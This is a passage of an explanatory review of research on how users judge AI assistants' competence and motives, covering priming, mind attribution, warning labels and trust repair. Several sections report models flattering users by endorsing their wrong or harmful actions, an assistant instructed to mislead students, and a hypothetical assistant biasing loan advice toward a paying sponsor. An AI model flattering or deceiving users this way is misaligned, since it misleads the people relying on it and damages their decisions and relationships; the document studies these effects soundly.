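Other people's descriptions of an assistant can shape what users think it wants. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. They had 310 people talk for about 30 minutes with a chatbot that offered mental health support, then decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, each person read one of three descriptions, which said that the chatbot had no motives, that it cared about their well-being, or that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. About half of them talked to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. Both programs worked the same way whichever description people had read.

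MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of those who read that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those who read that it had no motives, but only 44% of those who read that it was manipulative. Liu suggests that a warning about manipulation makes people form their own opinion.

The table shows how trustworthy people found the chatbot on a scale from 1 to 7. It groups the same people first by the statement they read and then by the motive they perceived after the conversation.

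| Chatbot | Grouped by | No motives | Manipulative | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Statement they read | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| GPT-3 | Motive they perceived | 4.37 | 2.38 | 5.17 |
| ELIZA | Statement they read | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| ELIZA | Motive they perceived | 1.88 | 1.35 | 3.13 |

Only the rows for the statements show a causal effect, because the researchers assigned the statements at random. With GPT-3, the caring statement produced ratings 1.3 points higher than the manipulative one. The difference between people who *perceived* caring motives and those who perceived manipulative ones was 2.8 points, but a bad conversation could have caused both the suspicion and the low rating.

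The statements made no detectable difference to trust in ELIZA. People who talked to it distrusted it and agreed strongly that it was repetitive and often made no sense. A reputation for caring may therefore help an assistant only if it performs well enough to make that reputation believable. With GPT-3, what people had read about its motives also affected how they judged its ability. Those who had read that it was caring rated its mental health advice as more effective (4.5, compared with 3.6 or 3.7 in the other groups), although everyone used the same model.

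MIT News also describes a feedback loop in which people who believed the chatbot was caring wrote more positively and so received more positive replies, while suspicion had the opposite effect. The published figures support only the negative part of this loop. Among people who perceived GPT-3 as manipulative, both the users' and the chatbot's messages became slightly more negative as the conversation went on. Among those who perceived it as caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive on one of two measures, but the users' messages did not change. These groups were also defined by what people concluded after the conversation, so the growing negativity may have caused the suspicion.

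The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It used GPT-3, which is many generations old, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication with a current assistant. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone followed the chatbot's advice. Later studies, including *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), have used other descriptions. A description can also be accurate, as when a label discloses that an assistant is meant to persuade.

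### How things turned out for the user

People may also infer an assistant's intentions from their own success, even when its behaviour is the same for everyone. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed two experiments in which people searched dangerous locations with a simulated robot. The robot entered each place first and advised whether to put on protective gear. Entering a dangerous place without the gear was always fatal, but putting it on took time. The researchers had scripted the robot's right and wrong recommendations, so people using the same version did better or worse only because of their own choices.

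Afterwards, participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on scales from 1 to 7. The benevolence questions included whether the robot was concerned about their welfare. In both experiments (199 and 159 people), those who had made more correct choices rated the same robot as more benevolent. Ten more correct choices were associated with a rating about 1.3 points higher in one experiment, which had 24 choices, and 1.0 point higher in the other, which had 45. The results for ability and integrity were weaker and differed between the experiments.

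Gurney and colleagues suggest that people who did well felt good and that this influenced their ratings, or that people who did badly preferred to blame the robot. The data cannot show which account is right, or even that success caused the higher ratings. Someone who already thought of the robot as a well-meaning partner might have paid more attention to its explanations and chosen better as a result.

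Good news can similarly make a system seem more accurate. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about their future investment behaviour. Those who received favourable predictions judged them more valid and reliable than those who received unfavourable ones. The finding concerns performance rather than motives, but a borrower could misjudge either. If the seven-year loan works out because interest rates happen to fall, the borrower may mistake the assistant's luck for good judgement, good intentions or both.

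### Suspicion of people and of machines

When someone stands to gain from breaking a rule, people seem to suspect an AI of hidden motives less than they suspect a human. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) asked people to read about companies that had put either an AI system or a human executive in charge of ethical compliance. In a study about a bank, 299 participants rated the AI's ulterior motives at 3.0 out of 7 and the executive's at 4.4. They also thought better of the bank when it used the AI.

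The scenario explains part of this difference. Participants in both groups read that the company tied its executives' pay to profits, so the human had an obvious financial reason to bend the rules and the AI had none. The study shows that people notice this conflict of interest, but it is weaker evidence of how they would compare an AI with a human who had nothing to gain.

In another study, with 601 people, Nyilasy and colleagues told some participants that the AI or the human had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. This raised suspicion of the AI from 2.9 to 4.8 and of the human from 3.6 to 5.3. People will suspect an AI if they have evidence against it, although these participants still suspected it less than a human with the same history.

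The researchers thought the preference for the AI came from lower suspicion, so they expected this information to remove the preference. Participants did become less willing to buy from the company, but the AI's small advantage stayed at about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The result does not support the researchers' explanation, but it does not rule it out, because the difference in suspicion had not disappeared either.

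Although people were less suspicious of AI, they did not generally prefer it. In a final study, 302 people used a slider from 0 to 100 to say whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes, with higher numbers favouring the AI. The average was 47 when the job was to apply existing rules and 34 when it was to decide what the rules should be. When participants explained their answers, 35% of those considering the rule-applying job mentioned that an AI lacks ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those considering the rule-setting job.

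None of these studies involved a chat assistant. Lacking selfish motives also doesn't make a system benevolent, since a calculator that has no wish to cheat a borrower has no wish to help one either. People's reasoning about Evalu8 applies only to the system's own motives, so a borrower who reasons that a machine has no use for money may overlook the company's financial interest.

### Intelligence, feeling and consciousness

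Colombatto and colleagues compared people's beliefs about ChatGPT's mind with how often they took its advice. They recruited 410 adults in the United States in the summer of 2024. In each of 40 trials, participants chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice, and could then change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

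Before or after this task, participants rated from 1 to 100 how far ChatGPT had conscious experiences and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Ten of these concerned intelligence, such as reasoning, memory and planning, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence, 12 for experience and 22 for consciousness. On the consciousness question, 43% of participants gave the lowest possible score.

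Participants disagreed with the advice on 39% of trials and switched to it in 58% of those cases. The beliefs related to this behaviour as follows:

- **Intelligence:** People who attributed more of it to ChatGPT took its advice more often (a coefficient of 0.31).
- **Experience:** People who attributed more feeling to ChatGPT took its advice less often (−1.04).
- **Consciousness:** The correlation with taking advice was −0.10. The researchers' Bayesian analysis could not settle whether there was a slight negative relationship or none, but it gave strong evidence against a positive one.

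The coefficients for experience and intelligence are not directly comparable, although the relationship with experience looks stronger. The statistical model includes an interaction between the two, so each coefficient appears to describe people whose rating on the other dimension was zero. For someone with average ratings, the published figures imply that ten more points for intelligence went with switching about four percentage points more often, and ten more points for experience went with switching one to seven percentage points less often. The range is wide because the paper rounds the interaction to two decimal places.

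People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to take it. Reported trust in ChatGPT's advice on this particular task was correlated with taking that advice (0.58). However, a survey that asked only about general trust would have suggested that believing an assistant is conscious makes people rely on it more.

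Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people see knowledge and memory as signs of accuracy, but expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased. Judgements of consciousness draw on both intelligence and experience, which relate to advice-taking in opposite directions, so the two relationships could cancel out. They did not test these explanations. The study is also correlational, so people who attribute feelings to ChatGPT may differ from others in some way that also affects how they take advice. For example, frequent users of companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and also took less of its advice.

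The study also did not measure perceived goodwill. The 20 mental states included guilt, admiration and resentment, but the researchers did not ask whether participants thought ChatGPT wanted them to do well. Participants also had little reason to wonder about its motives, because it had nothing to gain from misleading them about the population of Colombia. Beliefs about whether ChatGPT can feel might have different effects in other tasks, and Colombatto and colleagues suggest that they could matter more for advice about relationships or mental health.

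Taking advice more often did not help in this task. Participants were right 62.7% of the time on their own and 63.1% of the time after the advice, which was right 62.5% of the time. These averages imply that, of the advice that contradicted them, participants accepted about 60% of the right advice and 57% of the wrong advice, so they barely distinguished between the two. The procedure did not show them the correct answers, and they followed the advice slightly more often in the second half. Attributing intelligence to the assistant was associated with more reliance on it, even though it was no better at the task than its users.

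### Human-likeness and perceived goodwill

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured goodwill but not reliance. In July 2026, they showed 270 Reddit users in the United States an "AI Assistant" panel beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. For some people the panel only summarised the post, while for others it also listed topics and checked facts. About half of the panels also explained why the assistant had produced its output. Participants then rated the assistant's intelligence and human-likeness, and their trust in its ability, integrity and benevolence.

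In the randomised part of the study, the only reliable effect was that people who saw three functions thought the assistant had more functions. Showing three functions also seemed to raise perceived intelligence slightly, and the explanation seemed to raise perceived benevolence slightly, but neither effect remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Neither feature reliably changed how human-like the assistant seemed or any of the three kinds of trust.

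The other results are associations between ratings from the same survey. The table gives standardised coefficients, and those for intelligence and human-likeness are adjusted for each other.

| Rating of the assistant | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Human-likeness | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

People who thought the assistant was intelligent also tended to trust its ability, integrity and benevolence, and the relationship was strongest for ability. Among people who thought it equally intelligent, those who saw it as more human-like were more likely to think it had their interests in mind, but no more likely to think it competent or honest.

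Some of this pattern may come from the wording of the questions. On the intelligence scale, people rated the assistant between "incompetent" and "competent", which is nearly a rating of its ability. One benevolence question was whether the assistant had "my best interests in mind". Someone who thinks of it as a mere program may find this hard to agree with, even if they think it is very useful to them. The relationship could also run the other way, with people who feel that an assistant is on their side beginning to see it as more like a person.

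Participants generally did not see the assistant as a person. On average, they rated its human-likeness 2.6 out of 7 and its benevolence 4.1, close to the midpoint of the scale, which may mean that many had no view about whose interests it served. They had seen only one fixed panel and could not ask it anything. Still, they distinguished ability, integrity and benevolence clearly enough for Mao and colleagues to treat them as separate judgements, whereas the chatbot ratings in Lalot and Bertram's study formed a single factor.

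### Which attribution predicts reliance

Of the three attributions, intelligence has the best-supported link with reliance. Attributing feeling to the assistant was associated with less reliance in the population task, and nobody has yet shown whether believing in an assistant's goodwill makes people follow it more. Mao and colleagues' findings suggest why studies of human-likeness can easily miss this question. If human-likeness is mainly associated with perceived benevolence, a questionnaire that combines the three kinds of trust will understate that association, and people doing a factual task will have little opportunity to act on the benevolence they perceive.

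Gurney and colleagues had data on both perceived benevolence and behaviour, but their results do not show that seeing a robot as benevolent leads people to rely on it. In one of the two experiments, among people with the same share of correct choices, those who had followed the robot more often rated it as *less* benevolent. In the other experiment, there was no reliable relationship. People gave the ratings after the task, when they might already have lost a simulated life by following bad advice. The share of correct choices and the share of advice followed also overlap enough to make their separate effects hard to estimate. The results cannot show what people would have done if they had believed from the start that the robot cared about them.

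A better test would change what people believe about an assistant's motives while keeping its accuracy the same, and record how often they accept its right and wrong advice. Pataranutaporn and colleagues did the first part with statements about caring and manipulation, but measured only ratings. The test would also need a task in which the assistant or its developer could gain from bad advice, as in the choice between two loans.

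## Warmth, flattery and the sense of being cared for

A borrower takes out a seven-year loan without telling their partner, then asks an assistant whether that was so bad. The assistant replies that it is understandable to want to spare a partner worry. The borrower may conclude that the assistant has good judgement and is on their side. Neither conclusion follows if the assistant gives everyone the same kind of reply. Personal conversations like this are common. Stanford University (2026) says that almost a third of American teenagers report using AI for "serious conversations".

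Most research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong, has dealt with factual claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) studies *social sycophancy*, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. A model can do this while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them.

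An assistant shows warmth through its tone, for example with greetings, praise, sympathy and emojis. It can disagree warmly or agree in a neutral tone, so warmth and agreement need separate tests.

### Why agreement can pass for ability and goodwill

A user can reasonably treat an advisor's agreement as a sign of ability. As an invented example, suppose a user is 80% sure of their answer to a two-option question and thinks the advisor is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time). A good advisor would agree with this user 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a poor one 50% of the time. If the advisor agrees, the chance that the advisor is good rises from 50% to about 60%, and the chance that the user is right rises from 80% to about 90%.

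When an assistant agrees with everyone, its agreement shouldn't change how much users trust it or how confident they are in themselves. Users who don't know that it agrees with everyone will trust it more and become more confident in themselves.

Agreement can also make someone seem well-intentioned. A person who approves of what the borrower did may seem to have integrity, because they appear to share the borrower's principles, and benevolence, because they appear to take the borrower's side. But a friend who cared about the borrower's relationship might well tell the borrower to admit what they did.

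### How often assistants take the user's side

Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, on three sets of text. They calculated how often each model explicitly endorsed what the user had done.

| Text | Number of items | Models' endorsement rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 47 points above the human rate | 39% |
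| Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts |
| Statements describing harmful actions, such as deception | 6,560 | 47% | No comparison |

The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes the replies to a Reddit user who asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted human answer said that visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

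*Science* published a revised version of the study in 2026. The Decoder gives its figure for general advice as 48 instead of 47, with the other two unchanged. News coverage mostly repeated a single number. For example, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that AI affirms users 49% more than a human does. That number appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which are percentages or differences between percentages. If the human rate was 39%, as in the preprint, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general advice questions. That is more than twice as often as humans did, whereas "49% more" suggests about one and a half times as often.

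These rates exclude the many replies that took no clear position. The typical model clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action for only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. An endorsement rate of 47% therefore amounts to about one in ten of all the harmful statements. Some of the remaining replies may have endorsed the action implicitly, by helping without comment. Cheng and colleagues report that when they counted these replies in other ways, models still endorsed actions much more often than humans did.

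On the Reddit posts, the researchers let the models give only a verdict, so the 51% shows whose side they took but not how they would have worded their replies. The human verdicts also probably reflect American norms, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The rates describe assistants in mid-2025, and newer models have since come out. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the study by pointing to their recent work on reducing sycophancy.

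### Agreement, trust and feeling in the right

The preprint also reports two experiments on how agreement affects people, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 804 people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. For each post, the community had judged the author to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the author. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply or a version rewritten to find the author at fault.

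In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the model to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows the average rating with the agreeing assistant minus the average rating with the critical one.

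| Rating | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Performance trust | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust | +6% | +9% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the assistant again | +13% | +13% |

Both kinds of trust rose by similar amounts. Cheng and colleagues used the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, whose moral score combines questions about integrity and goodwill, so the results cannot show whether participants thought the agreeing assistant was more honest or just kinder.

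Participants apparently did not see the agreement as flattery. They described the assistant as objective, fair or honest about as often when it agreed with them as when it criticised them. The published version brings the total to 2,405 people in three experiments. According to The Decoder, telling participants that a response came from an AI made no difference.

The experiments had no neutral assistant, so it is unclear whether agreement raised trust, condemnation lowered it, or both. An assistant that treats someone's conduct as morally unacceptable for eight rounds, whatever the details, is not giving good advice either. The real conflicts were also ambiguous, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts were less ambiguous because the Reddit community had reached a verdict on them, but the participants had no personal stake in them.

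The outcomes were ratings and intentions. "Willingness to repair" was the average of participants' ratings of three statements, about apologising, doing something to make things better and changing oneself. Nobody recorded whether participants later apologised or used the assistant again.

In the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone, so that half of the replies were in a plain style and half sounded like a close friend. Tone did not affect how strongly participants felt they were in the right. According to ScienceAlert, co-author Cinoo Lee concluded that what matters is "what the AI tells you about your actions".

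Tone affected moral trust, but the combined effect of warmth and agreement was not the sum of their separate effects. The published coefficients appear to imply the following differences from a critical reply in a plain tone, on the 0-to-7 scale.

| Reply | Plain tone | Friendly tone |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | +0.41 |
| Agreeing | +0.61 | +0.39 |

By these figures, agreement raised moral trust when the tone was plain, but a friendly assistant earned about as much moral trust whether it agreed or was critical. This reading assumes that the critical, plain reply was the baseline in the statistical model, which fits the average differences in the preprint. The estimate of how tone and agreement combine is also imprecise. Still, the result suggests that an assistant might be able to tell people they are wrong without losing their moral trust if its tone is friendly.

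### What warning labels change

If an agreeing assistant influences people because they trust it, lowering their trust should weaken the influence. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 2,610 people, who discussed a real conflict with an agreeing version of GPT-4o set up as in the earlier experiment. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout:

- The basic label identified the chatbot as AI and not human.
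- The sycophancy label warned that the chatbot might agree with and validate users even when they were wrong.
- The impact label added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect on any measure, perhaps because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. The other two labels lowered trust, as described earlier. The table compares their effects, in standard deviations, with those of agreement in the real-conflict experiment by Cheng and colleagues. The figures for agreement are rough conversions from the published confidence intervals.

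| Rating | Agreeing instead of critical assistant | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | +0.27 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | +0.31 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use the assistant again | +0.31 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | +0.63 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.26 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

In this comparison, the labels removed more than half of the added moral trust and about a third of the added performance trust, but only about an eighth of the added feeling of being in the right. No label had a statistically significant effect on performance trust or the feeling of being in the right.

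However, the evidence that labels don't change the assistant's influence is uneven. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. For the impact label, the confidence interval rules out an improvement that large in people's willingness to repair the conflict. For people's sense of being in the right, the intervals include reductions of up to 0.19 with the sycophancy label and 0.20 with the impact label, so an effect large enough to matter is still possible. The estimated reductions of 0.08 and 0.09 were not statistically significant, but they are close to the significant 0.11 reduction in performance trust.

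A small drop in trust might also change influence too little to notice. If each standard deviation of moral trust made people feel 0.3 standard deviations more in the right, a label that lowered trust by 0.18 standard deviations would reduce that feeling by only about 0.05, which the experiment could not reliably have detected.

Trust still seems unlikely to explain most of the influence. Agreement raised each kind of trust by about 0.3 standard deviations and the feeling of being in the right by about 0.6. Even if that feeling rose one standard deviation for each standard deviation of trust, which would be an exceptionally strong link, the rise in one kind of trust would explain only about half of the effect.

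Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations, none of which they tested. One is that labels affect people's considered opinion of the assistant, while sycophancy works through feelings. Participants rated how far the chatbot made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for, and no label reliably lowered these ratings. This fits the explanation, but participants may just have been reporting accurately that eight rounds of validation made them feel validated, even if they knew the chatbot would do the same for anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Chan and Sengupta (2010), who found that flattery from other people influenced participants who recognised it as insincere.

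Another possibility is that people believe the warning but think it applies to others. Someone can accept that chatbots flatter users and still be sure they were right in an argument with their sister. Labels might also make people feel they understand how the system works, and so more comfortable relying on it.

The content of the replies suggests a further explanation. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeing assistant was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A label cannot supply that point of view, so the borrower may discount the assistant's sympathy and still not have thought about how their partner will feel on finding the loan statement.

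### Friendliness without agreement

Two studies from the Netherlands varied the assistant's tone but kept the substance of its answers the same. The first, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

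Participants then talked to an assistant that used a fixed set of arguments to suggest the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they answered both questions again. The warm version of the assistant praised participants' questions and used emojis. Some participants received explanations tailored to their work, studies or hobbies, with or without the praise and emojis.

| Assistant | Average drop in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
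|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The neutral, untailored assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most, but its lead over the warm, tailored one could be due to chance. Warmth made the untailored assistant less persuasive but had no reliable effect averaged across the tailored and untailored versions. The researchers suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that emojis made the assistant seem less competent. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed trust or the share of people who switched.

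In every group, more than half of the participants who initially approved the budget switched, but no group read the same arguments from a person or in a leaflet. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the switching came from the arguments and how much from the assistant. The question of whether to approve the budget also had no correct answer, so a switch does not count as over-reliance.

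*Personalized to Persuade* calls one of its trust measures "competent trust", but in the terms used here it measures integrity, because its three statements were that the assistant gave unbiased information, was honest and had integrity. People who scored higher on it were more likely to reject the budget after the conversation, as the assistant's arguments implied they should. This is a rare sign that intention-based trust and behaviour go together. But participants rated the assistant after deciding, so those it had convinced may have judged it more honest as a result.

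In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were correct. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. The warm version of the chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral version, but it began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic together.

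Warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong (a coefficient of 0.72, p = 0.030). The estimate for right answers was almost the same (0.66), though just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). *The Decision to Verify* presents warmth as leading people to accept wrong answers in particular, but these results give little reason to think that its effect differs between right and wrong answers. If warmth raises acceptance of both alike, it makes users more willing to follow the chatbot without changing how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Across all answers, the effect of warmth on agreement was not significant (p = 0.077).

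Warmth had no detectable effect on accuracy. With a chatbot that is right half the time, agreeing with it more would help about as often as it hurt. The statistical model also controlled for participants' self-reported trust in chatbots in general, which the researchers measured after the task. If warmth raised that trust, the estimates would leave out that part of its effect.

Warmth also did not detectably change whether people checked the answers. Checking depended mostly on personal habit, with 82 participants opening ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opening them for none. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven participants mentioned its warmth, three as a reason to trust it and four as a reason not to.

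Several differences in design could explain why agreement had clear effects and warmth did not. In the conflict experiments, the assistant judged something participants had done, whereas the warm chatbots at most praised their questions. The flood-barrier assistant was friendly, but without knowing what participants had decided, it argued against the budget that 71% of them had just approved.

The difference in tone was also modest. In the two studies, participants rated the neutral chatbots 4.5 and 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, and the warm ones 5.4 and 5.7. A cheerful greeting and a few emojis may do little to make someone feel cared for, particularly when the topic is a budget or plant biodiversity.

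The two warmth studies also differ from each other. In one, people answering factual questions often found sources that contradicted the chatbot, and the researchers suggest that a friendly tone can sway people who are unsure which source to believe. In the other, the flood-barrier study, participants had only the experts and the assistant to go on, and each made a single decision. These differences could explain why warmth seemed to increase agreement in only one of the studies, but so could chance, since the evidence for an effect is weak.

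### When training for warmth changes the answers

Researchers can rewrite an assistant's answers to sound friendlier without changing their content, but companies that train a model to be friendlier may not be able to keep the content the same. *Personalized to Persuade* cites work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) in *Nature* showing that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Where this happens, users have reason to trust the friendlier assistant less, even if its tone increases their trust.

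The two effects can combine. Suppose a neutral assistant gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and a user accepts 60% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. The user then accepts 12 wrong answers. If training for warmth reduces the assistant's accuracy to 70%, the user accepts 18 wrong answers. If the friendly tone also doubles the odds of acceptance, as *The Decision to Verify* estimated for wrong answers, the user accepts 75% of the answers, including about 22 wrong ones.

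Participants in both experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the agreeing assistant's responses more highly, so training on people's ratings can reward agreement, just as it can reward length or confident wording. Participants were also more willing to use that assistant again, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

Users may not notice the harm, because it can affect their relationships with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues cite another of their studies, in which sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions over time. They suggest that developers have assistants present several perspectives, or ask questions that help users think a situation through before validating what they did. Such an assistant might ask the borrower what their partner would say about the loan.

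## Reading errors as mistakes or as bad intent

An assistant tells a borrower that a loan has no penalty for early repayment, and the borrower later finds one in the contract. The penalty is the same whatever caused the error, but the cause determines which other answers the borrower should doubt. If the assistant misread the clause, it may misread similar clauses in any lender's contracts, but that is little reason to doubt its explanation of compound interest. If it left out the penalty because its maker earns a commission from the lender, the borrower should doubt every answer where the lender's interests conflict with their own, even on subjects the assistant handles well. The assistant may still be good at tasks in which the lender has no stake, such as translating recipes.

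Users have reason to lower their performance-based trust on similar tasks after an assistant makes a mistake. If the assistant has a conflicted motive, it is their intention-based trust that should fall, wherever interests conflict. Greater ability helps with mistakes but not with motives, and it can make bias harder to catch in an assistant that favours a lender.

### Five errors in the sponsor's favour

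It is seldom possible to tell the cause of an error from one wrong answer, but it may be possible from a series of them. Suppose a borrower checks an assistant's loan comparisons and finds five errors, all of which make a sponsor's loans look better than they are. If honest errors are as likely to hurt the sponsor as to help it, the chance that all five help it is 1/32, or about 0.03. If a biased assistant's errors help the sponsor 90% of the time, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The pattern is therefore about 19 times as likely with the biased assistant. By Bayes' rule, a borrower who initially thought bias was 5% likely should now think it is about 50% likely.

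This calculation assumes that honest and biased assistants make the same number of errors, so all the evidence comes from the direction of the errors. Small changes to the scenario weaken that evidence considerably.

| What happened | How much likelier under bias | A 5% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All five errors favour the sponsor | 19 times | 50% |
| Four favour the sponsor and one does not | 2.1 times | 10% |
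| All five favour the sponsor, but 80% of honest errors would too | 1.8 times | 9% |
| All five favour the sponsor, but come from one outdated list of fees | 1.8 times | 9% |

Honest errors might favor the sponsor if, for example, the assistant learned about loans from web pages full of the sponsor's advertising. An outdated list of fees can produce many errors, but these count as only one piece of evidence because they share a cause.

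To make the inference, the borrower needs to know which answers were wrong, who the sponsor is, whom each error favors and how honest errors are usually distributed. Users rarely know any of these. Most never learn the correct answers, and the company may not name its sponsors. A single user also sees too few errors to estimate the usual distribution, whereas an auditor could run the same comparison for hundreds of lenders. The errors a user finds may not be typical either, since someone who already suspects the sponsor will probably check the sponsor's loans most carefully.

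Even a clear pattern of errors would not show that anyone intended it. An assistant that learned from forum posts to favor long loans could make the same five errors as one whose maker earns a commission. The cause hardly matters for the next loan, but it matters more for the company's other products, because a company that takes commissions on its loan recommendations may also take them on its insurance recommendations.

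### What people infer from repeated errors

After the conversations, Jones and colleagues asked students to rate how likely it was that the advisor had made errors or had incorrect information, and how likely it was that someone had intentionally instructed it to argue for an incorrect answer. The table shows the average ratings, on 1-to-7 scales, from the first experiment, in which students saw the correct answers.

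| Assistant's record | Often wrong | Made errors | Instructed to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Mixed | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Unhelpful | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

The researchers had instructed the unhelpful assistant to mislead students. The students noticed that it was often wrong, but they rated accident and deliberate deception about equally likely. Its record suggested deception, because an assistant guessing between two options would have only a 1 in 16 chance of being wrong four times in a row, while one instructed to argue for wrong answers would be wrong every time.

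Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice and so might not be cautious enough with an AI that is working against them. The ratings support this only in part. Students rated the two explanations on separate scales and could reasonably consider both very likely, since an assistant instructed to mislead also gives incorrect information. The averages don't show whether individual students were undecided or disagreed with one another. Students also didn't overlook deception, which they gave a high rating of 5.9. But the consent form had told them that the study involved some deception, and the survey question suggested the idea again, which are hints that ordinary chatbot users don't get.

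Students who did not see the correct answers gave less consistent ratings. In the second experiment, their ratings of deception did not differ reliably between the assistants. In the third, those who had conversations rated the unhelpful assistant as more deceptive than the helpful one, but not as more often wrong. They may have noticed something suspicious in its arguments without identifying which claims were false. They still followed its final advice no less often than the helpful assistant's.

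### Apology and denial between people

Psychologists have studied how people regain trust after an apparent failure of competence or integrity. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) had 200 students play managers hiring a senior tax accountant. In a filmed interview, the recruiter told the applicant that, according to her last employer, she had understated a client's capital gains on a tax return. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. The applicant either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

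The apology generally worked better when the accusation concerned competence, and the denial when it concerned integrity. This pattern appeared in how honest students thought she was, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, but not reliably in their ratings of her competence.

Kim and colleagues explain the result by how people weigh good and bad behaviour. People take a success as strong evidence of competence, because an incompetent person could not have managed it, but they can attribute a failure to temporary circumstances. When judging integrity, they give more weight to bad behaviour, because they assume that an honest person would never cheat, while a dishonest person may act honestly when it is useful. Someone who apologises admits guilt and promises to improve. After a failure of competence, the admission does little harm to trust and the promise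 is believable. After a dishonest act, the admission confirms that the person is dishonest, and later good behaviour does little to restore trust.

The students had only the applicant's word, so they could not tell whether she deserved the trust she regained. In a second study, 444 students also read a ruling by the state accountancy board that found her guilty or innocent. They generally trusted her less when the ruling contradicted what she had said. But when she was accused of acting on purpose and the board found her guilty, a false denial left her no worse off than an honest apology on most measures. Denial could therefore win her undeserved trust if nobody investigated, with little added harm if an investigation exposed it. Neither denial nor apology fully restored trust to the level a separate pilot group reported before hearing the accusation.

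### Apologies from machines

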